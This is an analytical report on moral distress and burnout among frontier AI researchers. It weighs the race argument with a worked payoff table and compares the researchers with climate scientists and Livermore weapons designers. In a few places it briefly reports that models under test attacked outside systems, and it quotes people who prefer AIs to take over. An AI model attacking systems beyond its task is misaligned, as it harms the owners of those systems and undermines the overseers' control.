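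Sick leave is firmer evidence than a remark about morale because the person has stopped working, but it is weak evidence about the cause. Without the total number of staff, "several" people also gives no rate to compare with a hospital or a bank. The case is still informative because AISI's testers share the companies' deadlines and knowledge but did not build the models, so guilt over creating the technology did not make them ill.

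At the companies, the investigation dealt mostly with departures. Kommersant reports that many researchers had resigned, citing moral fatigue, psychological strain or doubts about the safety of their work, and that staff at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had complained publicly of similar problems. Someone who doubts the safety of their work may leave on principle without feeling distressed, so the number of resignations would not show how many people were distressed. A Google DeepMind employee linked colleagues' distress to the April 2026 agreement with the Pentagon, which concerned the technology's use rather than whether anyone could control it.

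### Three cases that test the definitions

The testers on sick leave look like cases of burnout, given their schedule. They would also be in moral distress if they had judged that a model needed more testing and could not get the time. Neither Kommersant nor Babel describes a tester who asked for a delay and did not get one. Asking the testers whether they would have felt better with the same workload on harmless software would help to settle whether they were also in moral distress.

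Distress over the Pentagon agreement fits Jameton's definition best. Employees who object to military work have judged it wrong, and a decision made far above them prevents them from acting on that judgement except by leaving. Some may also feel betrayed by leaders they trusted, which the older definition of moral injury includes. The newspaper's report came about five months after the agreement, so distress that lasted the whole time would probably count as persistent. But the evidence is one employee's description of other people's feelings, and it does not show who felt guilty, which would depend partly on whether they had worked on the technology.

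Jacob Coxon, whose resignation from Anthropic prompted many of that month's warnings, is the hardest to classify. Huxiu's *为什么顶尖的AI研究员，开始纷纷叛逃自己所在的公司？* (2026), a Chinese article based on New York Magazine's interviews with eight former employees of the big three companies, reports that the job at first felt to him much like any other mathematical research, and that he could leave the philosophical questions to other people. By the end he thought he might be truly frightened of the next model he helped train, or at least of the one after it.

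This sounds like anxiety about the future, since the catastrophe Coxon feared had not happened. It doesn't fit the strict definition of moral injury either, because there was no inhumane act for him to have committed or witnessed. But he also judged what the companies were already doing, writing that they were "gambling with our lives", according to Fortune (2026). A drunk driver who gets home without hitting anyone has still done wrong by putting other people at risk. Similarly, a researcher can think that a wrong is already happening even though the harm lies in the future.

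Coxon's judgement fits Jameton's definition, but the obstacle he faced fits only partly. He was free to resign, and did, but he could not slow the company down, and he described Anthropic's staff as people who understood the risks but were "locked in a race". Jameton had in mind obstacles inside an institution, such as a hospital's hierarchy, whereas this one lies largely in what rival companies do. Removing it would take a law or an agreement among competitors, and no manager at Anthropic could bring about either alone. The obstacle's location doesn't matter under VanderWeele and colleagues' wider definition, which requires only that the experience threatened his belief in the goodness of the institution.

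The nurse in Jameton's kind of case can see her patient suffering, but Coxon's distress is over a possible harm and depends on an estimate of risk. If that estimate is badly wrong, he has suffered over a risk that nobody was taking. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that Evan Hubinger, who still worked at Anthropic, replied to Coxon that he put the chance of the feared outcome at more than 10% within the next decade. The two men held broadly similar beliefs about the danger, yet one left and the other stayed. A high estimate of risk is therefore a poor guide to how much moral strain a person feels or what they will do about it.

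In 2015 Dorthe Berntsen and David Rubin reported that some Danish soldiers bound for Afghanistan had intrusive images of things that might happen to them there, and called these pretraumatic stress reactions. Coxon's fear was also about something that had not happened, but he dreaded what his own work might help do to everybody.

### A survey of people in high-impact work

Greenberg's team surveyed people who work on problems they consider unusually important. Clearer Thinking recruited participants through an open invitation on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site for that movement. A later post there presented the results as evidence about AI safety, but the invitation also covered climate change, animal welfare, global health and other causes, and it welcomed people who had left such work. Roughly 60 to 110 people answered each question. Most were aged 25 to 45 and had less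 than ten years' experience.

The median respondent chose six psychological difficulties from a list. The most common were trouble switching off after work (68%), impostor syndrome (the fear of being less competent than others think, 60%), burnout (59%), guilt (56%) and anxiety (54%). Fear of death, their own or other people's, was much less common at 22%. Just over half said such problems at least moderately reduced their effectiveness, and 45% had considered cutting back or leaving. Very few seemed to have a clinical anxiety disorder or depression.

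Even in a random sample this small, chance alone could shift these percentages by about ten points either way. This sample was not random, and people who are struggling have more reason than contented colleagues to answer a questionnaire about psychological challenges. The published figures also don't separate AI staff from people who work on factory farming, or identify which respondents work at frontier companies.

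The guilt figure is particularly easy to misread because a single box marked "guilt" can cover different problems. When Greenberg and his interviewer, Luisa Rodriguez, discussed it, they talked mainly about guilt over resting. One respondent wrote that because the world's needs are unlimited, "no amount of work registers as enough". A person can feel this guilt over doing too little good while being entirely sure that the work is right. A capabilities researcher who feels guilty about training a dangerous model has nearly the opposite problem, since working harder would make it worse.

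Several respondents said their anxiety fell once they began to do something about the danger, and a couple complained that the form gave them no way to say the work had improved their mental health. A questionnaire that lets people report only degrees of harm will overstate the overall toll. The responses also predate most of the year's alarming news, because Rodriguez recorded the interview on 12 and 15 June 2026, before the companies disclosed that models under test had attacked outside systems.

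In the forum discussion, Zsolt Kelly Bene questioned whether AI safety work is unusually hard on people. Bene compared the survey's results with figures the chatbot GPT had found for doctoral students and early-career academics.

| Difficulty | Greenberg's survey | Early-career academics |
|---|---|---|
| Switching off from work | 68% | 78% of doctoral students ranked work–life balance among their top five concerns |
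| Impostor syndrome | 60% | 42% of Australian doctoral students often had such thoughts |
| Loneliness | 32% | 24% of doctoral researchers near Berlin were severely lonely, during the pandemic |
| Hopelessness or depression | 29% | 24% of doctoral students had significant symptoms of depression |
| Thinking of leaving | 45% considered leaving or cutting back | 51% of postdoctoral researchers considered leaving over their mental health |

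Bene suggested that people in the field may attribute their unhappiness to the gravity of their work because that explanation is more flattering, though long hours, competition for status and perfectionism would explain much of it just as well. Another participant objected that academics have poor pay and insecure jobs, whereas AI safety is well funded, so similar rates of unhappiness in both would suggest that AI safety work does carry a special burden. Bene answered that many people in AI safety are insecure too, because they move between fellowships that last a few months. In one follow-up of 18 people who had completed a leading fellowship and its extension, 17% were unemployed five months later.

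The comparison cannot show that the rates are equal, because one set of figures comes from people ticking a box marked "hopelessness or depression" and the other from scores on a clinical questionnaire. But high percentages alone are not evidence of moral strain, since doctoral students in subjects that endanger nobody report them too. Bene's argument about insecure jobs applies poorly to frontier companies, where staff have salaries and often shares. If those employees were as unhappy as the fellows, insecurity could not be the main reason, but nobody has made that comparison.

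Rodriguez spoke to a couple of therapists who mostly treat people working on threats to humanity's survival. They described patients who are excited at first to have found something so important, then settle into a constant low-level state of emergency, checking the news compulsively and feeling unable to stop working. After some years, they said, this can turn into burnout, often in cycles of frantic effort and collapse. Other patients come to believe that nothing they do will matter.

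This account is a clinical anecdote. Therapists see only people who seek treatment, and nobody counted how many followed this path or compared them with another group, such as junior doctors. The account also describes exhaustion, fear and despair more than a conflict of conscience, though Greenberg's advice on treatment does fit such a conflict. He warned that the common exercise of weighing the evidence for and against a worry tends to fail with these patients, because they have already studied the evidence and concluded that the danger is real.

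### The comparison with climate scientists

Climate scientists have faced a similar problem for longer. *A scoping review of the impact of eco-distress and coping with distress* (Calabria and Marks, 2024) covers what researchers and the scientists themselves have written about it. One survey went to 233 authors for the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations' climate science body, and 92 replied. Of these, 61% reported anxiety, grief or distress because of climate change, and 21% felt it often. It had affected where 41% chose to live, they said, and whether 17% chose to have children.

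In 43 letters by climate scientists, frustration appeared 13 times, and hope and concern 11 times each, a mixture that resembles the ambivalence Hagtvedt found among AI developers. One scientist wrote that weather patterns "that delight me as a researcher chill my spine". Many coped by keeping their professional and private selves apart, joking about disaster or concentrating on solutions. Calabria and Marks found no sign of mental illness as such. They regard the distress as an understandable response to a real threat, so, like Greenberg, they doubt that trying to think about it differently will help.

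A study of 215 Lithuanian climate experts, which the review includes, separates emotions about right and wrong from emotions about consequences. Moral emotions concern either other people, like contempt, or oneself, like guilt and shame. Emotions about consequences concern either the past, like regret, or the future, like worry. Coxon's public statements mostly combine worry about what will happen with indignation at his employers. Yu-Ting Kuo's regret over the facial recognition system that government agencies misused concerns a harm that had already occurred. This division is more useful for describing reactions to possible harms than a choice between moral distress and anxiety, because it allows for one person feeling both kinds of emotion.

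The analogy with climate scientists is closest for government testers and outside critics. Like many climate scientists, they study a danger that others create and feel that nobody in power acts on their warnings. The analogy is much looser for people who train frontier models, because their own work may add to the danger. Climate scientists sometimes feel guilty about belonging to the generation that caused the damage, but few have to ask whether their research is the cause. Scientists also agree that people are warming the planet, whereas AI researchers disagree widely about the risk of extinction. A therapist can therefore safely treat a climate scientist's beliefs as accurate, but has no comparable consensus to rely on with an AI researcher.

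Calabria and Marks suggest that moral distress and moral injury may be useful concepts for describing climate scientists' experience, but they urge caution because there is little data. Only seven of the articles they reviewed contained original data, and three of those drew on the same collection of letters. Their article totals are also inconsistent. They report that 20 articles remained after screening and that they included 17, but they list 21.

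### Ethics workers and people who test models with disturbing material

The clearest accounts of institutional obstacles come from people whose job is to raise ethical problems. *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (2023) draws on 25 interviews with ethics workers in technology companies. Colleagues mostly approved of the workers' stated goals, but the workers met many kinds of resistance when they tried to put those goals into practice. This fits Jameton's definition well, because the workers know what they want to do and the organisation gets in the way.

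Malone-Gawu (2025) found something similar in interviews with nine practitioners for *Beyond the Algorithm*, a doctoral dissertation on bias in AI systems. They described patchy enforcement of ethical standards and having to defend fairness against deadlines and budgets. Malone-Gawu concludes that people's early intentions to design responsibly weaken over time because policies are vague and development is fast. Rest might help someone recover from these arguments, but it would not make the company more likely to listen. Nine people are too few to show how common such pressure is, and the dissertation concerns AI practitioners in general, not the staff of frontier companies.

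Testers can also suffer from the content of their work. Red-teamers often play malicious users, coaxing a model into producing violent or abusive material so that colleagues can block it. In *When Testing AI Tests Us*, Pendse, Gergle and colleagues argue that this role-playing creates distinct risks to mental health, and they propose protections borrowed from actors, therapists, conflict photographers and content moderators. They reason from these similar occupations and do not measure how many red-teamers are harmed. The likely harm also differs from Coxon's, because a tester may be certain that the work is right and still be haunted by what they had to write or read, much like the contractors in Kenya who sorted such material for OpenAI's filter.

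### Whether anyone has measured moral injury at frontier companies

No published study appears to have measured moral injury among the staff of frontier AI companies, although tools for measuring it exist. One review found 22 measures of moral injury, or of the events that may cause it, in military populations alone, and VanderWeele and colleagues propose a general questionnaire for use in any occupation.

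A quick survey of AI staff could easily mislead. When the British Medical Association surveyed more than 1,900 doctors, 78.4% said that moral distress resonated with their experience and 51.5% said the same of moral injury, according to Beadle and colleagues. Recognising oneself in a description is much easier than meeting a definition that requires persistent distress. AI staff might well answer the same question similarly, which would show that many felt uneasy but not that half had suffered lasting harm.

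To establish whether distress persists, researchers would have to question the same people at least twice, some months apart. They would also have to follow those who resigned in between, because a survey of only current employees would miss anyone whose distress had led them to leave.

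## The reasons researchers give for continuing

Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and Evan Hubinger stayed, although both thought that AI might kill everyone. Some researchers who stay hope for enormous benefits from AI, and some admit that they enjoy the work or want the money. The most carefully argued reason is the race argument, that stopping is pointless or harmful because less careful rivals would carry on.

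### What company researchers told Jasmine Sun

Sun, the journalist who reports on Silicon Valley's AI scene, interviewed researchers at frontier companies off the record for an hour each. Some were friends, some acquaintances and some strangers. In a podcast interview that Qureshi recorded on 4 June 2026, she said she had asked them what advice they would give an ordinary 17-year-old, someone in a random American state who gets Bs and doesn't think much about AI. Almost all of them, libertarians and leftists alike, said they had no idea. Most called it a scary time and doubted that many jobs would be left.

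The question is good because researchers can't answer it with a forecast about humanity as a whole. They may believe that AI will make everyone rich by 2050 and still have no useful advice for a teenager who needs work in 2030.

Sun also asked why they were building the technology and whether doing so felt dissonant. In the 80,000 Hours transcript, she says the most common answer was hope. These researchers expected AI to cure diseases, perhaps even death, and to make goods so cheap that people could live on a universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, instead of wages. They were willing to accept a painful transition to get there.

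Other researchers believed that the path of technology is fixed, so somebody will build superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) whatever they do. Sun found this more disturbing. In her account, people go on to reason that if Anthropic left the race, OpenAI, xAI and Google would keep competing, so a worried person might as well be inside, making the product safer, and might as well get rich too.

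In San Francisco, people who want to get rich talk about escaping the "permanent underclass", meaning everyone who will have no economic power once AI does most of the work. Sun thinks the phrase is partly an edgy joke, but she has heard young workers give it as their reason for joining an AI company. A friend of hers, a PhD student at Berkeley, said that about half of her cohort had decided to graduate early to take such jobs.

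A few people told Sun that they did not care whether humans stay in charge, or even preferred that AIs take over. One man at a conference worried that "the monkeys", meaning people, would still be in charge. Sun describes people with this view as influential in the AI community but does not say that they work at frontier companies, and she doubts that the view is common there.

Sun said that she probably wouldn't build the technology if she held her interviewees' beliefs, so she came to the interviews with a view of her own. The interviews took place before the summer's incidents, and some interviewees may have changed their minds since. But people who write under their own names give many of the same reasons, and their versions are easier to examine.

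### The race argument step by step

Joe Carlsmith (2025) gives the fullest first-person version in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*. He joined Anthropic to help design Claude's character after about seven years studying the dangers of AI at Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation. He thinks AI has a double-digit percentage chance of destroying humanity's future. Unlike the hopeful researchers Sun met, he doesn't think that cures and economic growth currently justify that risk. The only viable justification he sees for trying to build superintelligence is that someone else may build it otherwise.

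Set out in full, the argument has four premises and a conclusion:

1. Others will build very powerful AI whether or not we do.
2. We are more careful than they are.
3. Our taking part does not speed up the race much.
4. People inside a company can change its decisions.
5. Therefore, taking part is better than abstaining.

The prediction that others will build it anyway is partly self-fulfilling, because each company cites its rivals as a reason to continue. In his resignation posts, quoted by Fortune, Coxon asked researchers whether they should put their heads down because "it's happening anyway" or call for different conditions. Governments have also given up dangerous technologies before. The anthropologist Hugh Gusterson, who studied American nuclear weapons scientists, often heard from them that nobody could put the genie back in the bottle. He answered in an interview with Guernica that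 South Africa had dismantled its bombs, that Ukraine, Kazakhstan and Belarus had given up the weapons they inherited, and that Taiwan, Brazil and Argentina had stopped before building any.

A defender of the race argument can accept all these examples, because most of those countries yielded to outside persuasion and the largest nuclear powers kept their weapons. The examples show that governments can halt a technology, but not that rivals would stop if one company did.

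The prediction is weaker when an individual uses it. Ben, the imaginary engineer who counted his share of the danger as zero because a colleague would do the same work, assumes that his employer could easily replace him. Sun points out that companies offer some researchers $100 million pay packages because so few people can do what they do. A researcher's claim that their departure would change nothing becomes less plausible the more their company pays to keep them.

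A careful company can make AI safer while also speeding up the race, so both effects have to be weighed. Suppose AI has a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, and a careful company then joins the race with a 30% chance of building the decisive system first. If its system would be half as dangerous as a rival's, the overall risk falls to 8.5% (0.7 × 10% + 0.3 × 5%). But the newcomer also attracts investment and speeds up its rivals. If having less time makes every company's system 25% more dangerous, the overall risk becomes about 10.6%, which is higher than it would have been without the careful company. The two effects cancel out when the danger rises by about 18%.

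Nobody knows the real figures, but Carlsmith judges that Anthropic does more good than harm, because he feels worse when he imagines today's industry without it. He is less sure of this than he would like to be, and adds that a fair comparison has to include what Anthropic's staff would otherwise be doing. The company's own history is some evidence against his judgment. Its founders left OpenAI to create a more safety-minded company, but *'Gambling with our lives'* (Huamani, 2026) describes the two as in steep competition while both prepare to go public.

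A company can also be more careful than its rivals and still not be careful enough. In his reply to Coxon, quoted in The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, Hubinger wrote that Anthropic was trying its best but did "not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence". According to the same article, Anthropic abandoned one of its unilateral safety commitments in February 2026. A critic on the Effective Altruism Forum, in *Several promising software engineers have asked me*, proposes the stricter standard that a company would notice if its efforts were failing and stop until it understood more, and says every major company fails it. This is a serious objection to trusting Anthropic, but it does not refute the race argument, which requires only that the company be safer than whoever would take its place. However, employees of several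 companies can each believe this about their own, and they can't all be right.

The claim that insiders can change decisions is the easiest to check against cases. In *Why I left Google DeepMind*, Alex Turner describes trying in February 2026 to persuade Google to stop supplying the US Department of Homeland Security, which oversees immigration enforcement. Turner wrote to Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, who had spoken out on the subject. Dean suggested emailing the chief executives of Google, Google DeepMind and Google Cloud. Turner was puzzled that Google had such contracts if Dean cared so much and had so much leverage. A single attempt proves little, but it suggests that even a senior, sympathetic insider may not be the person who decides.

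Ray Kidder, a veteran designer at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, one of America's two nuclear weapons design centres, had more success. In the late 1980s his managers insisted that ageing bombs would become unreliable without test explosions. The Institute for Advanced Study's *How Do You Know a Nuclear Weapon Works*, an essay by Gusterson, describes Kidder as the laboratory's one public dissenter. He told Congress that the tests were unnecessary, but lost the argument at first. In 1993 the energy secretary, Hazel O'Leary, invited him and two other physicists to debate the laboratories' directors in front of her. The meeting went badly for the directors, and the United States gave up testing for good. Kidder's inside knowledge mattered a great deal, but he used it to convince politicians rather than his managers.

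Carlsmith expects insiders to help in ways such as doing safety research on the newest models and sharing evidence of danger. But he is wary of any plan that relies on Anthropic doing such things when they would cripple its business.

Even if all four premises are true, the conclusion doesn't quite follow, because researchers have alternatives besides abstaining. They could work for a government testing body or campaign for limits on the whole industry. Carlsmith replies that limits buy time for safety research, which somebody still has to do. This defends his own job much better than it defends a capabilities researcher's. Carlsmith himself says that, to a first approximation, an employee tends to strengthen whatever the company is already doing.

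Some people also think it wrong to take part in imposing such a risk on others, even if their taking part would make the results slightly better. Carlsmith has no full answer to this, but he says he has a fairly strong intuition that some safety researchers he knows are right to work at companies he considers more harmful than Anthropic.

Under this argument, evidence of danger is also never a reason to stop, because the more dangerous the technology looks, the worse it seems to leave it to careless rivals. A person who relies on the argument needs a separate rule for deciding when to leave.

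### A payoff table for two companies

Many employees would prefer everyone to slow down, but they don't ask their own company to slow down alone. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* compares their position to the prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does best by acting selfishly, although both would do better if both cooperated.

Two companies, A and B, compete for a market worth 100 points. If they move at the same speed, they split it equally. If one races while the other slows, the racer gets 90 and the other gets 10. The chance of a catastrophe is 2% if both slow, 10% if one races and 20% if both race, and each company counts a catastrophe as a loss of 100 points. A company's payoff is its share of the market minus its expected loss from a catastrophe. When both race, for example, each gets 50 − (0.2 × 100) = 30.

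| | B slows | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A slows | A gets 48, B gets 48 | A gets 0, B gets 80 |
| A races | A gets 80, B gets 0 | A gets 30, B gets 30 |

If B slows, A gets 80 by racing and 48 by slowing. If B races, A gets 30 by racing and nothing by slowing. A therefore does better by racing whatever B does, and the same is true for B. Both race and get 30 each, although each would get 48 if both slowed. A promise to slow would not help, because each company would still gain by breaking it.

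The result depends on how large a loss the companies consider a catastrophe to be. If they count it as less than 400 points, or four times the value of the whole market, racing is better whatever the rival does. Above 500 points, slowing is better whatever the rival does. Between 400 and 500, each company does best by doing the opposite of its rival. A company can't lose more than it is worth, but an employee who cares about everybody's life could easily put the loss far above 500 points.

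According to the table, that employee should want the company to slow even if its rival doesn't. Many employees don't, so they must disagree with one of the numbers. The table assumes that the danger halves, from 20% to 10%, when one of two racing companies slows. Someone who accepts the race argument thinks the remaining racer would be the careless one. If they expect the danger to rise to 22% instead, they should prefer racing to slowing alone, however much they dread a catastrophe.

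The two motives for racing therefore call for different remedies. The frightened employee would gladly slow down if the rival did, and needs only good evidence that it has. A company that thinks mainly of its market share would cheat, so it also needs a penalty. A fine of 40 points for racing would cut the payoff for racing alone from 80 to 40, below the 48 from slowing together. It would cut the payoff when both race from 30 to −10, below the zero from slowing alone. Both companies would then slow, neither would be fined, and each would be 18 points better off than without the fine.

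This explains why people ask governments to restrain their own employers. Axios reports that signers of the Pacing the Frontier statement said "intense competitive pressure" kept any company from slowing down alone. Sam Altman also told reporters that pacing the technology was in everyone's interest. This fits the table, in which the companies also gain from the fine.

An agreement between two companies would not be enough, however. American companies and officials fear that slowing down would hand the lead to China, and a developer outside the agreement could win the lone racer's 90 points. Real companies also face this choice repeatedly, so each could punish the other later for cheating, but that threat helps much less if they expect the winner's lead to become permanent.

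Some decision theorists argue that people in such a dilemma should choose as they would want everyone who reasons like them to choose, which would mean slowing down. Carlsmith answers that some competitors seem determined to press ahead regardless of what others do. Their choices don't depend on reasoning like his, so he can't expect them to slow down because he does.

### Benefits, curiosity, money and colleagues

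Hope for great benefits is a reason to build AI, but only a weak reason to build it fast. About 60 million people die each year, so if AI would end all death, a year's delay would mean 60 million more deaths. With eight billion people alive, each percentage point of extinction risk amounts to 80 million expected deaths. A year's delay would therefore prevent more expected deaths than it allowed if it lowered the risk of extinction by more than 0.75 percentage points. For example, someone who puts the risk at 10% should accept the delay if another year of safety research would bring it below 9.25%. Counting future generations would strengthen the case for delay. Carlsmith reaches a similar conclusion without these figures, and thinks that even selfish people would probably do better to wait a few years.

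A less ambitious version of this reason is that customers like the products. Lovkush, a blogger, describes a house party at which a friend told an Anthropic capabilities researcher that people who work for frontier companies are committing an evil act. The researcher said it would be a waste of time to repeat the standard arguments, but mentioned that Anthropic makes things people pay for and find valuable. Asked later whether AI could cause human extinction within 10, 20 or 40 years, the researcher replied, "Yes, of course." Lovkush admits to a shaky memory of the evening. If the account is accurate, the reason fits poorly with the researcher's belief about extinction, because payment shows that customers value the product, while people who have never used it share the risk.

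Few researchers justify continuing by saying they enjoy the work. Carlsmith gives "I want to be part of the action" as an example of a bad reason hidden behind the race argument. A person could hold both reasons and never need to find out which one motivated them.

Money raises the same difficulty, and Anthropic employees discussed it openly in the comments on Carlsmith's post. One commenter said the company offered mid-level engineers and researchers about $550,000. Another, Adam Scholl, asked why Carlsmith was comfortable taking shares when his work might lead him to conclude that a model was unsafe to release. Carlsmith agreed that the conflict of interest was real and was worst for the company's leaders, who hold the most shares and influence. He said he would accept the shares for now because of what he could do with the money, such as give it away, help his family and perhaps raise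 children.

An Anthropic employee who holds shares was less worried, saying their own shares hardly ever came to mind when they argued inside the company for things that would cost it money. A reader replied that people aren't aware of everything that influences them. The employee accepted this but thought other influences were much stronger, including their social surroundings, a stable and prestigious job, and the attraction of being in the know.

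Giving the money away does not remove the conflict of interest. According to one comment, Anthropic matches early employees' donations three to one on up to half of their shares, and later employees' donations one to one on up to a quarter. An early employee with shares worth $1 million could give away half, and charities would receive $2 million. If the company's value halved, they would receive $1 million. Employees who plan to donate to AI safety therefore have an unselfish reason to want the company to do well, and such a reason may be harder to distrust than greed.

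People in these discussions mostly describe loyalty to colleagues as a source of bias. One commenter recalled an argument that having friends and colleagues who all believe the same thing probably distorts judgement more than owning shares does. Carlsmith plans to stay in touch with people who disagree with Anthropic, but has not promised to resist being persuaded by his colleagues.

### "I would leave if ..."

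Some researchers answer the doubts about their motives by naming a condition under which they would resign. Neel Nanda said he would resign if he stopped believing that his work directly reduces the risk. Carlsmith said he would have a strong reason to leave if Anthropic's rules or pressures kept him from writing in public as he wants to. He also hoped that if he came to think working there was wrong, he would admit his mistake and go. But he thought he would most likely leave for more useful work elsewhere.

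Other people could partly check the condition about public writing, because they could see whether he had stopped writing publicly. Nanda's condition is harder to check. A red line constrains a person most when it names an observable event, such as the release of a model that failed a particular safety test, and sets a deadline for acting.

Holden Karnofsky, who works at Anthropic, has said that no level of AI ability would by itself make him halt development. He was speaking only for himself, in an interview quoted in the comments on Carlsmith's post. If a model could do unlimited harm and showed concrete signs of wanting to, he would not want to be part of it. In less certain cases, he would ask what a pause would achieve, since it might lead to serious regulation, or rivals might dismiss it and carry on. This is a reasonable way to decide, but it leaves the hardest cases to a political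 judgement that he would make at the time, inside the company, under the pressures that a red line set in advance is meant to resist.

At the party, Lovkush suggested that frontier researchers should publish their red lines. The Anthropic researcher expected people to copy a standard statement that would have no consequences. Lovkush then proposed that everyone should state every six months that they had reflected on the risks and benefits of their job and had decided to stay or leave. This would commit nobody to a rule they may regret, and would make it slightly harder to stay just from habit. The researcher disliked the idea of a regular conversation about it, which sounded to them like an inquisition, but could not find a good reason against it.

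### *Nuclear Rites* and the weapons scientists of Livermore

Gusterson's *Nuclear Rites* (1996) is the best-known study of how a workplace resolves this sort of doubt. Gusterson, a former anti-nuclear activist, moved to Livermore in 1987 and lived among the laboratory's staff for about two years, sharing houses with them, attending their churches and joining their sports teams. Yee (1998) points out in a review of the book that Gusterson relied more on interviews than on watching people work because the laboratory was secretive. The last 14 pages are comments by nine of the people he studied, including laboratory workers and activists, so readers can see where they objected.

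Many of the scientists were liberals who had opposed the Vietnam War, not the hawks he had expected, and about three-quarters were active Christians. One told him that working on conventional weapons would be immoral because armies use them. This scientist saw nuclear weapons as a deterrent and was convinced that nobody would ever fire them. Hugh DeWitt, a physicist at the laboratory, wrote in *At Peace With The Bomb* (1989) that most of the staff thought this was enough to justify their careers.

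Gusterson argues that new recruits learned to feel at ease. The laboratory "molds their fears, their joys, and their excitements", according to a passage from the book reproduced by the Los Alamos Study Group. Staff called a bomb a "device" and spoke of "collateral damage" instead of dead people. Secrecy rules kept them from discussing their work with outsiders, even their spouses, who might have objected. Testing their designs reassured them most. In an interview, *Finding Rich Fodder in Nuclear Scientists* (Dreifus, 2002), Gusterson described designers who spent 18 months preparing for an explosion. He thought that when the bomb went off with the strength they had predicted, they felt that they controlled the weapons and not the other way round.

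Gusterson's own experience is the most striking evidence. He arrived with nightmares about nuclear war, but over time he came to share the scientists' calm and the nightmares stopped. He wasn't building bombs, so neither a salary nor an interest in physics can explain the change. But the Soviet Union also collapsed in those years, which probably eased the fears of many people who had never met a weapons scientist.

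Not everyone at Livermore adapted. MIT Technology Review's *Inside the Bomb Factory* (1997), a review of Gusterson's book, retells its accounts of three scientists who watched bombs explode above ground. One found the sight interesting. Another admired it but felt a heaviness that left him with lasting misgivings. The third crouched in terror and wet himself, and eventually stopped working on such weapons. The reviewer complains that Gusterson shows how colleagues quieted one another's qualms but declines to say whether the qualms were justified.

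Weapons scientists most resemble researchers at frontier AI companies in how they justify their work. They said they built bombs so that nobody would use them, while some AI researchers say they build dangerous systems to stop others from building worse ones. Both reasons depend on what a rival does, so a change in the rival's behaviour tests them. When Mikhail Gorbachev proposed a ban on nuclear tests, DeWitt wrote, the laboratories' managers had no intention of giving up their lucrative work. AI companies would face a similar test if governments offered an enforceable agreement to slow down, because a company that raced only from fear of careless rivals would accept it.

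People who justify their work this way may also object when their own side undermines the justification. American Scientist's *An Ethical Evolution* describes the historian Sarah Bridger's argument that scientists objected to Ronald Reagan's planned missile shield because it threatened deterrence, the basis of their moral case. If AI researchers are similar, they will probably protest most when their company drops a safety commitment, because they work there on the grounds that it is more careful than the others.

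Matias (2026), in *Strange Stability*, draws a less flattering parallel from the historian Benjamin Wilson's work on Cold War science. Wilson describes a doctrine of "development without deployment" and says that experts gained money and influence by advising the government on weapons and arms control. Matias notes that their 1968 warnings closely resemble this year's warnings about AI. The likeness doesn't make either set of warnings false, but a person can build a career on both restraining a technology and developing it.

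The comparison also fails in how people talk about the danger. Gusterson's scientists seldom mentioned what their bombs would do to people, and MIT News' *Anthropologist explores weapons-science culture* reports that they did not fear the weapons. Hubinger and Nanda publicly estimate the chance that AI will kill everyone. A workplace where staff say this openly has not quieted doubt the way Livermore did, although people may get used to a frightening number if they repeat it often enough.

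A bomb that explodes as predicted reassures its designer, but new AI models keep surprising the researchers who build them, and some have attacked real systems during testing. If Gusterson is right that successful predictions made weapons scientists feel in control, AI researchers should find it harder to feel as calm.

The weapons scientists could also leave part of the responsibility to others. A bomb harms its target only after someone orders its use, and DeWitt's colleagues regarded that as a matter for political leaders in Washington. Customers use AI models every day, so researchers can see benefits that deterrence could never show. But this also means the company cannot claim that nobody will use what it builds. Researchers who fear losing control of a model think the disaster could begin in their own building, without an order from anyone.

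## Pace, secrecy and automation in daily work

Some researchers at frontier companies report working 70 hours a week or more, even though AI now writes most of the code at Anthropic and does a growing share of OpenAI's research tasks. The hours leave them little time for anyone outside work, and handing tasks to AI can make them less sure of what they are building.

### Sprints of more than 90 hours

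In August 2026 the BBC published interviews with current and former staff of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google, who described "sprints", periods of long hours before a company releases a product or feature. According to Slashdot's *AI Fails to Deliver a 4-Day Work Week*, which quotes the article at length, sprints at OpenAI and Anthropic can last many weeks and involve more than 90 hours of work in seven days, or almost 13 hours a day with no day off.

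A former OpenAI technical employee, who left in 2025, reported working at least 70 hours in most weeks. TechSpot reports that they now work 50 to 60 hours at another AI start-up, except during sprints. They recalled frequent "crisis meetings" at OpenAI, and harsh performance reviews after which colleagues suddenly lost their jobs. Two Meta workers, one of whom had left, said managers moved people onto urgent AI projects without giving them a choice, which staff called being "drafted". Meta has reportedly softened this practice. OpenAI and Anthropic did not respond to the BBC, and Meta and Google declined to comment.

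Olsen and Bobrowsky (2025) wrote in the Wall Street Journal report *AI Employees Put In 100 Hour Work Weeks* that top researchers and executives regularly worked 80 to 100 hours a week. They found this pace mainly in small teams that improve core models or build new abilities into products, and these teams often kept working after lower-paid colleagues had gone home. Axios' *Overwork is so back* (2025) also describes the overwork as limited to a small group of in-demand experts, some of them earning seven figures.

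All these hours are self-reported, and researchers who compared such reports with time diaries found that people who report very long weeks tend to overstate them. The best independent evidence is corporate-card data from Ramp, an expense-management company. It showed a surge in takeaway and delivery orders from San Francisco restaurants between noon and midnight on Saturdays, far above earlier years and other American cities. The data suggest that more people in the city were working at weekends, but they don't separate frontier companies from start-ups or show how long anyone worked.

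### What explains the hours

Sprints end with a release, so deadlines explain the peaks in working hours, but not why a normal week has 70. The former OpenAI employee also went in at weekends just to catch up or check that nothing had broken.

Competition better explains the normal weeks. Madhavi Sewak, a researcher at Google DeepMind, told Olsen and Bobrowsky that people with good ideas know they are in "a competition against time". Nolan (2025), in *Some Silicon Valley AI startups are asking employees to adopt China's outlawed* "996" schedule, describes start-ups that expect 12-hour days, six days a week. Rilla, a New York company that sells software for monitoring sales staff, warns applicants to expect weeks of about 70 hours, according to Slashdot's *AI Gold Rush is Resurrecting China's Infamous 72-hour Work Week*. Competition and the hope of getting rich are evidently enough to make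 people work those hours, even if they don't believe humanity's future depends on their product.

Mission also affects work at frontier companies. Josh Batson, a research scientist at Anthropic, said the company's concern with building ethical AI drives his work. He and his colleagues are trying to improve their understanding of models faster than the models change. Mission and competition are hard to separate for safety researchers, because every advance by a rival leaves them less time to understand the technology.

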